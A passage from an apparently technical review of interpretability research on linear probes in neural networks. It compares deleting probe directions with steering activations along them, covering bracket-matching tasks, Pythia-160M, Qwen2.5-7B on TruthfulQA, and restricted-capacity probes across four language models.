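The number of deleted directions also mattered when Sharma and colleagues removed directions that a probe used to predict distances between brackets from their networks. Deleting eight directions lowered the model's accuracy by 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1, but deleting 16 lowered it by 0.316 and deleting 32 by 0.458. Deleting random subspaces lowered accuracy more at each of these sizes, with a drop of 0.485 at eight directions. However, removing the parts of the attention mechanism's inputs that corresponded to the eight probe directions cut attention to the matching bracket by 0.778. The same restricted subspace can therefore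 look unused or important depending on where the researcher intervenes.

Even when a deletion test is reliable, the layer where deletion does the most damage may not be the layer with the most accurate probe. *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the bracket task and found that probe accuracy was highest in the last layer, layer 11. Deleting the probe's direction did the most damage in layer 7, where it removed about 30 percent of above-chance accuracy, compared with 19 percent in layer 11. This comparison used single-direction deletion, so it shows where the model is most sensitive to that deletion, not which layer it relies on most for the property. The results also varied widely between training runs.

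### Steering with a restricted probe

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of deleting it. Nolting and colleagues steered the activations of gorilla images towards the opposite sex in a middle layer, then checked which other gorilla the model matched to each image as most similar. In 24 percent of cases, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4 percent for random directions. Steering by age worked much less well, although the age probe was nearly as accurate as the sex probe. The model therefore responds to the sex direction, though other directions may also carry information about sex.

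The direction that detects a concept best may also be a poor one for steering. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B along the difference between the class means, which changed its score on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by up to 0.058. Steering along the logistic regression's weights left the score between 0.325 and 0.330, within the range for random directions, although that probe was much better at detecting hallucinations. The steering experiment covered one model and one dataset. By the paper's definitions, adding the mean difference should make answers less truthful, but the paper reports the opposite, probably because of a sign error in the description.

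Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tried to make probes better for steering by restricting what they can read. In this paper, "capacity" means how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in a given direction, not a probe's ability to fit labels. In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, most of this sensitivity was in a few dozen directions, which varied with the text.

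For each of 50 concepts, they averaged the sensitivity over example texts and kept the 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 directions with the highest averages. They then trained a linear probe, projecting its weights onto these directions after every step. To test the probe, they added its direction to the model's activations while the model wrote, and a language model graded the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept.

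With 128 directions, the median steering score rose by 118 percent for Gemma, 57 percent for Qwen, 23 percent for Mistral and 17 percent for Llama. Median accuracy at detecting the concepts fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, so a researcher who chose probes by detection accuracy alone would have rejected the ones that were better for steering.

Cover's result implies that a yes/no probe confined to 128 fixed directions can fit random labels on only about 256 examples, versus about 7,000 for an unrestricted probe on Gemma. Steering probably improved because Shafran and Geva chose the directions for their effect on the output, not because the probes had lower capacity. Confining probes to 128 directions chosen another way, such as by variance, would separate the two explanations. The restricted probes often steered about as well as a plain difference of means, which needs no such restriction.
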